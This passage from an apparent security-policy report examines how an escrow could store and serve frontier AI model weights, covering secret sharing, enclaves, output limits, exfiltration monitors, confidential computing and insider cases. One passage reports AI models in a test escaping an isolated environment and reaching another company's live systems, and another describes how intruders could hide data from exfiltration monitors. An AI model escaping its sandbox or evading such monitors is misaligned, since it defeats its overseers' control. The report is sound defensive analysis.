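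In a small example with the prime 17, the key 7, *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, the five shares are 15, 16, 10, 14 and 11. Holders 1, 2 and 3 recover the key as 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3) = 45 − 48 + 10 = 7, and any other three can do the same with different multipliers. Holders 1 and 2 on their own know only that the key is *f*(3) − 3. Since *f*(3) could be any of 17 values, and each gives a different key, they learn nothing about the key, however powerful their computers are.

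The choice of threshold is a trade between theft and failed release. Suppose a thief has a 0.1 probability of compromising each of the five holders, independently of the others. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the probability of compromising at least three is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086.

A single holder with the whole key would lose it with probability 0.1, so the split makes theft about twelve times less likely. If each holder is unavailable with probability 0.1 when the beneficiaries need a release, the same formula gives the chance that too few holders take part.

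| Rule | Probability that a thief gets the key | Probability that release fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.081 | 0.0005 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.0086 | 0.0086 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.0005 | 0.081 |

These figures assume that the holders' failures are independent, which is unlikely. If all five store their shares in the same model of secure hardware, one flaw could expose them all. If the probability of such a flaw were 0.02, the risk of theft under the 3-of-5 rule would rise from 0.0086 to about 0.028. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, on every network link between sites. Escrow holders could also use different suppliers. If no more than two of them used any one supplier's hardware or software, a single flaw would give a thief at most two of the three shares needed.

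Alliances are harder to diversify. If three of the five holders are close allies whose secret services share systems, a thief who gets into one may get into all three. The risk under the 3-of-5 rule then returns to 0.1, so splitting the key has not reduced it, however carefully the custodian vets the individuals. Forethought's plan to split the weights among nine founders has a similar weakness, because five of the six needed to decrypt could be members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

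Alliances may hinder release even more. The beneficiaries will want the key when the depositor has cut them off, and the depositor will then be pressing its allies to refuse. Three reluctant allies are enough to block a 3-of-5 release, so 0.1 is much too low an estimate of the chance of unavailability in the case that matters most.

The risk of theft also grows over time. If each share has a 0.1 chance of being stolen each year and stolen shares remain useful, the chance that a thief has three or more after five years is about 33 per cent. The holders can prevent this build-up by adding a new random curve that equals zero at *x* = 0. This changes every share but not the key, and old shares cannot be combined with new ones to recover it. Doing this every year lowers the five-year risk to about 4 per cent, provided that the holders destroy their old shares and expel any intruder before each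 change.

A developer could also sabotage its deposit by handing out shares that do not combine to recover the key. Five holders form only ten groups of three, so the custodian's machine can test every group before the developer erases the key.

Shamir's method still requires one machine to have the whole key when splitting or rebuilding it. Threshold cryptography, a family of related techniques, lets holders jointly create and use a decryption key that no single machine ever has in full. NIST, the American standards agency, was still hosting preview talks on such schemes in October 2026. These schemes would do little for a sealed deposit, because the readable weights still end up on one machine. Most of them also depend on public-key encryption, the part of cryptography that now looks least certain.

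### Splitting the weights instead

The parties could split the model itself, giving each holder some of its layers. They would not need a key, and no vault would contain the complete model. But a thief with most of the layers could try to retrain the rest, so a partial theft would still have value.

In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind (2018) measured how hard it is to recover a missing part of a model. They trained two image classifiers as well as game-playing programs, wiped part of each model, usually one layer, and retrained the model until it performed as well as before. They assumed that a thief would have all the original training data and the rest of the model. Full recovery took about 40 per cent of the original training in many settings, including both image classifiers, and partial recovery was often much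 quicker.

The type and position of the missing part mattered more than its size, which hardly mattered. Two versions of one image classifier, one about ten times the size of the other, were equally hard to complete. Game-playing programs were harder to restore because the thief no longer had a skilled player to generate useful experience, but they became easier once the thief had records of past games. Martic and colleagues stress that 40 per cent is an upper limit on the difficulty, because they tried only four ways of retraining and faster ones probably exist.

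These models were small and of different kinds from today's language models. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a 2024 survey, still found relatively little work on splitting models for shared control. Research on shrinking and repairing language models gives some indirect evidence. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) found that a little retraining after deep layers were removed mainly repaired the join between the remaining layers and did not have to teach the model new knowledge.

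Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, removed layers from LLaMA-3-8B and briefly retrained what was left. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the best versions scored about 60 with a quarter of the layers gone, 42 with half gone and 12 with three-quarters gone. They could choose the least useful layers to remove, whereas a thief has to accept whatever is missing. When they removed half the layers at random, the score was about 20. A thief who lacked one holder's quarter of the layers might therefore have a damaged but usable model after brief retraining, while one who lacked half would have a much weaker model.

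A thief can also approximate missing layers. In *All is Not Lost*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) trained models of up to 1.5 billion weights. Whenever a middle block was lost, they replaced it with an average of its neighbours and continued training. The largest model ended up only slightly worse than one that had lost nothing. The method fails when neighbouring blocks are lost together, so each holder should get a long run of consecutive layers.

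*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent result. The method repeatedly inserts a random transformation and its inverse between neighbouring parts of a running model. The two cancel out, so the model's answers do not change, but parts stolen at different times no longer fit together. In tests on Llama-3.2-1B, using a new transformation every 30 seconds slowed the model by about 3 per cent. Repairing a full set of mismatched parts took at least 60 per cent of the computing needed to train from scratch. The scheme assumes that most participants are honest, and the tests simulated the whole network on single machines.

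A repair cost of 60 per cent of the original training cost is still too low to protect an escrow. If a model cost $500 million to train, a thief would have to spend $300 million repairing the stolen copy. That would stop a criminal gang, but it is well within the $1 billion budget that RAND assumes for an OC5 attacker. The repair would also cost less as training became cheaper. By contrast, if a key is split into five shares and three are needed to reconstruct it, a thief with two shares learns nothing about the key.

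Plain splitting also makes release harder, because any holder can block it by withholding its part. The parties could give each part to two holders, but a thief could then steal it from either one.

Splitting weights makes more sense when several parties want to run a model together without any of them having all of it. *SLIP* (2024) proposes keeping a small, critical part of a language model with a trusted party and the rest on an untrusted machine. It offers evidence, but no general proof, for its hypothesis that every language model can be divided safely. Nobody runs a model while it is in a sealed deposit, so the parties lose nothing by splitting the key instead of the weights.

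### Encryption that has to last

A thief can copy the encrypted drives now and wait for a way to open them. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already harvesting encrypted data to unlock once AI breakthroughs mature, according to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026).

A later break in the encryption matters less for weights than for most state secrets. The names of secret agents may stay sensitive for decades, but a stolen model loses most of its value within months, so the main concern is a break within a year or two of the deposit. In December 2026, American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat.

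The deposit itself needs only symmetric encryption, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts the file. The usual choice is AES with a 256-bit key. The best general quantum method for guessing keys would cut the work from about 2²⁵⁶ steps to 2¹²⁸, which is still infeasible.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an improved attack on a weakened form of AES, which does not affect any system in use. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), the attack covers 7 of the 10 rounds of scrambling in the 128-bit version and needs 2¹⁰⁵ pieces of text chosen by the attacker. The 256-bit version has 14 rounds, and a 5.6-terabyte deposit contains only about 2³⁸ blocks, none chosen by the thief.

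Public-key encryption is less certain. It lets people who have never met agree on a key over an open line, and its safety depends on mathematical problems that experts believe are hard. A large quantum computer would solve the problems behind the most common older systems. Several of the new standards use problems about lattices instead, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

In November 2026, Anthropic presented a quantum algorithm for attacking some structured lattices, the family behind ML-KEM, the new American standard for key exchange. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, reviewed it in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Against ML-KEM, the algorithm needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far out of practical reach. It matters because larger keys would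 add much less protection against quantum computers than people had thought. The panel expects the attack to improve but does not know whether improvements will threaten the standard. Anthropic reported no better attack that runs on ordinary computers, and none on unstructured lattices.

An escrow can mostly avoid this uncertainty. Its few parties can meet and hand over key shares in person, so they never have to send the key over a network. Breaking ML-KEM later would then not decrypt the deposit, because AES and Shamir's method do not depend on lattices. If the holders have to send secrets remotely, for example to refresh their shares, they should follow CIRG's advice: use the highest security level, combine it with a scheme based on different mathematics so that a thief must break both, and make each scheme easy to replace.

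NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) describes crypto agility as the ability to replace algorithms while preserving security and continuing operations. Sealed deposits get much of this automatically, since each new model can arrive encrypted with a new key and the best current cipher. The custodian can also add a second layer of encryption to older deposits without exposing the weights. Neither step protects a copy that a thief already has. Hardware is less flexible. DiMolfetta's *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (2026) reports the NSA's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

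### Where a thief would strike

A sealed deposit is very hard to steal from while in storage. A burglar who empties the vault or a host government that seizes the drives gets nothing readable. Under a 3-of-5 rule, two corrupt key holders with a copy of the file cannot open it.

The developer's own copy has none of this protection and is in use every day, so for most of the year it is a better target for a thief than the escrowed copy.

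A thief who preferred to target the escrow would aim at the deposit ceremony, when the whole key exists and people and machines from several states gather on a date fixed in advance. The neatest attack would be to rig the key-generating program to produce numbers the thief can predict. The file would still look properly encrypted, but the thief would need only a copy of the drives to decrypt the weights. The parties can defend against this by each supplying a random number and combining them, because the result is unpredictable if at least one number is truly random and secret.

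Updating the escrowed weights more often creates more opportunities for theft. If five developers each deposited three models a year, and each ceremony, including any verification run, carried a 1 per cent risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 14 per cent. A custodian could lower that chance by accepting fewer models, but the weights in escrow would then be older.

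Releasing the weights ends the protection that sealed, offline storage provides. Each beneficiary that receives them becomes another place from which they can be stolen, so the model is only as safe as the least careful beneficiary. The custodian could require beneficiaries to pass a security inspection before they receive anything, but it would have to inspect them long before a crisis, and more than once.

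## Running escrowed models without letting the weights out

Once a cut-off triggers a release, the custodian can either send the weights to the beneficiary states or keep them and run the model on the states' behalf.

Sending copies gives thieves more places to attack. If twelve states each receive the weights, and each independently has a 3 per cent chance of losing them in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97¹², or about 31 per cent.

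Live custody adds only one site, so in this example it is safer if the custodian's risk stays below 31 per cent a year. Staying below that limit is harder than it sounds, because running a model exposes the weights far more than storing them does. The weights are readable the whole time the model is running, and an intruder who controlled the machines could hide pieces of them in the model's answers.

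### The weight enclave and its narrow exit

Thiergart and colleagues give the fullest design for running a model at SL5, the level that a pool of current frontier models needs. Their weight enclave is part of a larger network with no connection to the outside world. The enclave's machines run only software that staff have tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write or test code there. Shielded cabinets block stray electromagnetic signals that could reveal what the chips are doing. Each enclave stays within one building, and no network link may join two enclaves directly.

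In case these measures fail, hardware at the boundary also limits how fast data can leave. The limit does not depend on software, so even an intruder with full control of the enclave cannot send the weights out faster than it allows.

How long a limit on outbound data would delay a thief depends on the rate allowed. A one-terabyte model, which is smaller than Kimi K3, would take about 11.6 days to transfer at 1 megabyte per second and about 3.2 years at 10 kilobytes per second. At the slower rate, the model would lose its value to a thief long before the transfer finished.

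But the model's answers have to leave over the same connection a thief would use to send out the weights. A token takes up about four bytes as text, so a service that produces a million tokens a second sends out 4 megabytes a second. At that rate, a thief could send out the whole model in about 2.9 days. Compressing the weights first would shorten that time. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports 16-fold compression with little loss on a small model, so a safe limit on outgoing data needs a wide margin.

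The table assumes that each person using the model receives 50 tokens a second, a reasonable speed for a chatbot.

| Outgoing data per second | Tokens per second | People served at once | Time to leak 1 terabyte | Time after 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kilobytes | 2,500 | 50 | 3.2 years | 72 days |
| 1 megabyte | 250,000 | 5,000 | 11.6 days | 17 hours |
| 4 megabytes | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 2.9 days | 4 hours |

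To keep a compressed one-terabyte model from being smuggled out within six months, the custodian would have to limit output to about 4 kilobytes per second, or a thousand tokens a second, which is enough for 20 people. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output it needs to send, and they have not settled on a figure for the limit. They suggest saving bandwidth by, for example, removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they are sent. This would help, but not enough to serve a dozen governments.

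### Connecting users in a dozen countries

The draft standard is mainly for developers that use their best model in their own research. These developers can do without outside users, but an escrow exists to serve outside users.

A custodian could comply with the draft by extending the isolated network to its users. The network may include distant offices if they meet the same building rules, such as interlocking doors at every entrance, no wireless devices and at least two authorised people present at all times. Each beneficiary could have one such office in its capital, where its cyber-defence staff would use the model. However, Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even several layers of encryption can secure a long-distance line against a state. Such an office would also not help a hospital whose software calls the model thousands of times an hour.

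Hospitals and banks would need a gateway, a small group of machines that pass plain text between the enclave and the outside but never have access to the weights. A gateway violates the draft's ban on outside connections, so a custodian that built one could not claim to meet the draft's definition of SL5.

There are good reasons for the ban. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in July 2026 OpenAI tested several models in an environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. A gateway would also have to let in questions from outside, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that existing filters cannot reliably catch inputs a sophisticated attacker designs to subvert a model.

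The gateway can at least check the answers it sends out. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the weights, the question and the seed can therefore work out which token the software should have picked. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes that a separate, trusted machine repeat the calculation. An intruder who hides data in an answer has to change some of its tokens, and the trusted machine will find that they do not match its own results.

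Uncompromised servers produce mismatches too, because tiny rounding differences can decide between two nearly tied tokens. An intruder can hide data among these mismatches. For one test model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues calculate that their check would leave an intruder less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic to use. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about a day. The checking machine also needs the weights, so it would have to be inside the enclave.

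If that figure held in practice, the custodian could raise the limit from 4 to about 800 kilobytes per second and still keep a compressed one-terabyte model inside for six months. The custodian could then serve about 4,000 people at once, enough for some ministries but not for whole economies.

In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) built a simple alarm from the earlier rules and found that it missed one kind of attack completely and went off on nearly every honest stream of answers. Their own monitor adds up weak evidence over many answers. When the intruder did not know the seed, the monitor raised the alarm after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model, and it gave no false alarms.

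An intruder who knew the seed could change only tokens that were nearly tied. The monitor failed to detect some of these attacks over all 250 answers in the test. The fastest undetected attack leaked about 0.03 bits per token. At a million tokens a second, it would take about eight years to leak a terabyte, or six months after 16-fold compression. Over that much time, the monitor might detect attacks that it missed over 250 answers.

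Small secrets are harder to protect. At 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit key would leak in about 8,400 tokens, or a few long answers. A thief who already had a copy of the encrypted deposit could then decrypt it. The custodian should never put the deposit key on a machine that produces answers, and should encrypt its working copy under a different key.

The monitor also needs a sample of normal traffic for comparison, and a new sample if users start asking different kinds of questions. A custodian that first opened its service during a crisis would have no such sample.

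### What confidential computing protects

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a processor normally has to decrypt data before working on it. Confidential computing also keeps the data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the chip that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read.

The same hardware can provide attestation, which is signed evidence of what software it is running. As the machine starts, it computes a hash of its software and signs the result with a key that only genuine hardware should have. Attestation suits an escrow because the parties do not fully trust one another. Before approving a release, the depositor could check that the custodian's servers run only the agreed software. A beneficiary could check that the custodian's staff cannot read the questions it sends to the model.

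The main chip makers and cloud companies already sell confidential computing, though *AI Security Priorities* notes that they have no common standard for attestation. Current AI chips also protect less than SL5 requires. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation and code checking on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the protected part of an ordinary processor in the same machine. A thief who breaks into that processor can therefore undermine the AI chip's protection.

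Signed software leaves another gap, because an intruder might copy the weights out by running approved operations in an unapproved order. Chips could refuse any sequence that staff had not approved, but Thiergart and colleagues know of this feature only in research designs, and commercial chips lack it.

Physical attacks are a bigger problem. In 2025, researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, in which someone with access to a server places a small device between its memory and its main board. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), TEE.fail is cheap and takes about three minutes, but the attacker must also control the operating system. TEE.fail works on the latest Intel and AMD products. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying they extracted secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines.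 With those keys, an attacker could run AI work without the hardware's protection while the attestation still appeared valid.

The manufacturers do not treat this as a fault in their products. Intel (2025) repeated that its technology is not meant to stop physical attacks of this type, and SecurityWeek reported that AMD takes the same position.

Confidential computing is useful against a remote hacker or a curious administrator, but weak against whoever controls the building. A custodian can partly compensate with guards and inspections, but nobody would stop a beneficiary from tampering with a server in its own data centre.

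### Encrypted copies in the beneficiaries' own data centres

The custodian could also give each beneficiary an encrypted copy that only approved hardware and software can unlock. In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released an open standard for doing this, the Weight Custody Manifest.

The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the approved serving software and the required hardware evidence. The model's builder and the custodian both sign it. To load the model, a server requests the decryption key from a key-release service run by the custodian. The service sends a single-use challenge, and the server replies with an attestation tied to that challenge and to a temporary encryption key of its own. If the attestation matches the manifest, the service sends the decryption key, encrypted so that only that server can open it. The server must then renew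 its permission at set intervals, or stop running the model and erase the key.

An escrow would have to handle renewal carefully, because whoever controls renewal can switch the model off. Giving the depositor a say would recreate the "kill switch" that the beneficiaries were trying to escape. If the custodian alone controlled renewal, a saboteur could stop the model in every country at once by disabling the key service.

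There is little public evidence so far that the system works on real hardware. The public test suite runs 91 checks on synthetic evidence and skips the cryptographic verification of AI chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). OPAQUE says it has also run the key exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers.

In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, describes a demonstration program that released a placeholder key to approved software and refused it to a modified version. He acknowledges that the demonstration loaded no weights and used no protected chip. He also warns that approved software may still be unsafe. If the serving program has a function that exports the weights, signing the program does not remove that function.

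A more serious weakness, which Pogorelec also points out, is that the key service cannot tell a genuine signature from one made with a stolen hardware key. TEE.fail showed that such keys can be stolen. A beneficiary would have the server, plenty of time and perhaps a capable intelligence service. It would have to cheat to get the weights, which might deter some governments, but a determined one could probably succeed.

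### A box that nobody can open

*AI Security Priorities* proposes closing the physical gap with a secure weight module, a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the computing on them. It would run only the fixed operations a model needs to produce answers, with no operating system or general-purpose instructions. Its circuits would carry the weights only from a write-once memory to the part that does the calculations. If someone tried to open the device, it would erase its secrets.

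Companies already use sealed modules of this kind to guard cryptographic keys, but those contain fairly simple chips. A module for running model weights would need the computing power of a full AI chip, and a model the size of Kimi K3 would need dozens of these modules, connected by encrypted links. Existing standards for tamper resistance were not written for state attackers. A finished module is probably several years away.

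Someone would also have to control the keys that prove a module is genuine. With today's protected chips, the manufacturer does so by default. A beneficiary might worry that the US government could order an American manufacturer to stop vouching for the modules, so the parties would have to decide early in the design who controls the keys.

A working module would be most useful to states that want the model within their own borders, because each could host a device that it could use but not open. Theft would be much less likely than with ordinary copies, and the service would not depend on a single site.

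### Distillation

Even a perfect module would not stop users from learning from a model's answers. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the replies, without having to break in anywhere. Brown and colleagues note that the distilled model usually performs significantly worse than the original, and the developer still needs its own chips.

Limits on outgoing data barely slow distillation. At 10 kilobytes per second, an uncompressed one-terabyte model would take 3.2 years to leak, but a billion tokens of answers can leave in under five days.

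In a September 2026 advisory, America's NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They say the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share, used intermediaries to get around geographic restrictions, and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one. They call distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

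China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers worldwide use, including American ones, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

It is harder to judge how much of China's progress distillation explains. The agencies say it has made the companies' development significantly faster and cheaper, but it is probably only part of the explanation. The billions of tokens involved are few compared with the seven trillion that Brown and colleagues give for the initial training of Alibaba's older Qwen2, so distillation has not replaced ordinary training. But a fairly small number of well-chosen answers can teach a model a lot about how to reason, and the agencies say DeepSeek targeted reasoning.

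The risk an escrow adds depends on how widely the developer already offers the model. Anyone can try to distil a model on general sale, so a custodian's service would add little risk. If the developer restricts a model to a few partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, the custodian's service might be the easiest place to query it.

The custodian would at least know its users and could give each state a quota. But beneficiaries will want to keep their questions private, and if confidential computing hides those questions from the custodian, its staff cannot look for the patterns that reveal distillation. An automatic monitor inside the enclave could look for them and report only suspicious totals, if the beneficiaries trusted its software. The custodian could also withhold the model's reasoning, as *AI Security Priorities* suggests, but this would make the answers harder for honest users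 to check. The paper treats distillation as an open problem for many uses of AI.

### Choosing between copies and live custody

The three arrangements possible with today's hardware differ in who could take the weights and in what could interrupt the supply.

| Arrangement | Where readable weights exist outside the developer | Can the custodian withdraw access? | What could interrupt the supply |
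|---|---|---|---|
| Copies for beneficiaries | Every beneficiary's data centre | No | A shortage of chips or engineers in that state |
| Encrypted copies on approved hardware | Protected chips in every beneficiary's data centre | Yes, unless the beneficiary has broken the hardware | Failure or sabotage of the key-release service |
| Live custody | One enclave | Yes | An attack on the site or its lines, or an order from the host government |

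Live custody looks clearly better for a model with dangerous hacking skills, because one stolen copy could do great harm and the users who most need such a model are small teams of cyber defenders, who could work from isolated offices. Copies make more sense for an older model that open models have nearly matched, because theft matters less and users would not depend on a distant gateway.

Live custody also does not have to expose the weights every day. The custodian could build the enclave in advance but keep the deposit sealed until a cut-off. If cut-offs lasted one month a year on average, readable weights would be at the custodian's site for about a twelfth of the time. The beneficiaries would wait longer for service, perhaps by a few days, while the key holders met and the machines loaded the model.

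An enclave that nobody had used would probably fail when it was needed. The custodian could avoid this by running an open-weight model of similar size on the same machines until the escrowed model was needed. Its staff would get practice, the beneficiaries would get a useful service, and the expensive chips would not stand idle. But an intruder could break in during that time and wait for the escrowed weights to arrive, so the custodian would have to wipe and inspect every machine before loading the weights, which would delay service when the beneficiaries were most impatient for it.

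## Insiders and staff from many states

A custodian's employees have passes, passwords and good reasons to be in the building, so one of them could get past many of the defences that stop an outsider. Developers have the same problem, but it is harder for a multilateral custodian because the governments behind it will expect jobs for their citizens, and some of those governments run the intelligence services most likely to attempt a theft.

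Member states would have honest reasons to want their own people on the escrow staff. A beneficiary would want to know that the deposit exists and that no other member is getting early access to it. But an employee placed there to watch the other members for his government is also well placed to spy for it.

International bodies usually forbid their staff to take instructions from governments, as the United Nations Charter does, but they have few means of enforcing the rule. Governments other than an employee's own might also recruit him. The Soviet Union placed the diplomat Arkady Shevchenko in one of the most senior posts in the UN Secretariat, where the CIA, the host state's intelligence service, recruited him. He secretly worked for the agency for more than two years before he defected in 1978.

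### Vetting without a common government

No clearance system covers a group of states that includes rivals. The nearest model is NATO's, in which each member vets its own citizens under common rules and the others accept the result. If the custodian used that system, a government could clear its own spy to work there.

The SL5 draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, offers a system that a company can run without a government. It assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on how much access the job gives to protected models and critical infrastructure. The lowest level covers jobs with ordinary corporate access, and the highest covers the few people who handle weights.

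| Level | Background checks | Obligations added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A long disclosure form, modelled on the one for US government clearances | Non-disclosure agreement, consent to monitoring |
| 3 | The same form | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Also verified interviews with the person and with referees | Dual-authorisation rules, notice of travel |
| 5 | As at level 4 | Special rules for handling weights, limits on work after leaving |

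Level 1 staff are rescreened every 18 months and level 5 staff every 13 months. Monitoring also increases with level, from occasional criminal-record checks and account audits to close observation of everything level 5 staff do on the most sensitive systems. Level 5 staff may enter the protected rooms without an escort, but under the two-person rule nobody may work there alone. Everyone else, including level 4 staff and visiting technicians, needs a level 5 escort the whole time.

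Under dual authorisation, two people must approve any sensitive operation on weights or keys, and at least one of them must be at level 5. Thiergart and colleagues consider this rule especially important because private vetting is weak against a sophisticated adversary.

Several of these rules would work badly in a multilateral body. Reporting foreign contacts is useful in an American company because most staff rarely deal with foreign officials. At the custodian, every colleague from another member state is a foreign contact, and talking to one's own embassy may be part of the job. American arms-export rules use a narrower test. According to Just Security, nationality alone does not bar someone from controlled technical data if the employer relies on a host-government clearance or screens staff for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there. A custodian could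 copy this test, but its member states would have to agree on a list of suspect countries that might include some of them.

Limits on later employment are even harder to enforce. A former employee will often return to his own country, where the government may want to hear about the site and courts are unlikely to punish him for talking. The custodian could withhold part of his pension, but it should assume that each member state will eventually learn whatever its citizens knew about the building, the alarms and their colleagues' money troubles. The defences therefore must not depend on keeping the layout secret.

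Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5. They also have no settled way to screen non-US citizens or staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard, and most of a multilateral custodian's screening would be of this kind. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* describes two routes under development, the five-level system and a formal partnership in which a government investigates and approves the staff. The government route gives the strongest assurance but may need new laws.

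Full government vetting can fail too. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for nearly nine years until his arrest in 1994, and passed two lie-detector tests in that time. A government's larger advantage is probably counterintelligence, which includes finding out whom foreign services are trying to recruit. *AI Security Priorities* argues that SL5 needs this kind of support and that companies cannot supply it themselves. An American developer can ask Washington for help, but a custodian would have to ask its members, who will be reluctant to share secret sources with a body that employs their rivals' citizens.

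A custodian can divide information among its staff more easily than a developer can. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) warned that American clearances are too slow for the AI industry, which depends heavily on foreign technical staff. She also thought that dividing information into small compartments, as the government does, would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. A custodian does no research, however, so it loses little if the person who maintains the drives never learns how the serving software works.

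### A. Q. Khan and the Urenco centrifuges

The best-known theft from a multinational technology project involved a contractor's employee. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands created Urenco under a 1970 treaty to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate out the form of uranium needed for reactors and bombs. In 1972, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Europe, joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner.

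Khan's limited security clearance did not cover the enrichment plant at Almelo, but he visited it with his employer's consent. In late 1974 he spent 16 days there helping to translate secret German centrifuge designs into Dutch. By then India had tested a nuclear device, and Khan had written to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services.

Frits Veerman, who shared an office with Khan, noticed centrifuge drawings at Khan's home and warned his superiors, who did not act. The Dutch authorities separately grew suspicious in 1975, after Khan asked pointed questions at a trade fair in Switzerland, and FDO moved him away from centrifuge work. That December, Khan left for Pakistan with copied designs and a list of the companies that supplied the parts. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in the 1970s, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan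 so that it could keep watching him.

Pakistan based its first centrifuges on the stolen designs and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict two years later because prosecutors had not properly served the summons.

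The partnership helped make the theft possible. The partners worked in different languages, so somebody had to translate the designs, and Khan, an employee of the Dutch contractor FDO, ended up reading West Germany's secrets. FDO's mistake was to let him go where his clearance did not allow because he was useful there. A weight custodian would also need translators, electricians and auditors. It should set their clearance levels according to what they can see or touch, whoever employs them, and refuse entry to anyone without the required clearance.

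Pakistan needed years of engineering to turn the drawings Khan stole into enriched uranium, whereas a state with enough chips might have a stolen model running within days. Nobody can memorise several terabytes of weights, and guards can search people for drives. But a determined person could memorise a 256-bit encryption key, which can be written as 24 words from a list of 2,048, and guards could not find it by searching them.

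### Linwei Ding and Google's AI secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, used his authorised access to take AI secrets from the company, which required little skill. His job was to help chips in Google's data centres run AI workloads efficiently, so he could read confidential documents about the hardware and software. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) alleges that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. He copied the text into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

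Google was reasonably careful by ordinary standards. According to the indictment, it logged file transfers, limited network access for employees travelling in China, and compared staff login locations with badge scans. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets while working with Chinese* (2024) reports the allegation that another employee weakened this last check by scanning Ding's badge at his American office while he was in China.

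In early December 2023 Google noticed a new batch of uploads. Ding told an investigator that he had uploaded the files to keep a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier files or the Chinese start-up he was running. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the start-up's chief executive, and only then searched his network history and found the year of uploads. The FBI searched for evidence on 6 January, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

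In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The material filled more than 2,000 pages and covered Google's chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge upheld the trade-secret convictions but threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

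The judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, with nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

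Ding's clumsy theft went unnoticed at Google for a year, so a careful one could probably go on for longer at a busy organisation. Google had the records that exposed Ding, but nobody had reason to look at them among all the other activity at a huge company. A sealed deposit would produce so few records that people could read them all. If staff open the vault four times a year, inspectors from every member can watch the recordings of all four visits.

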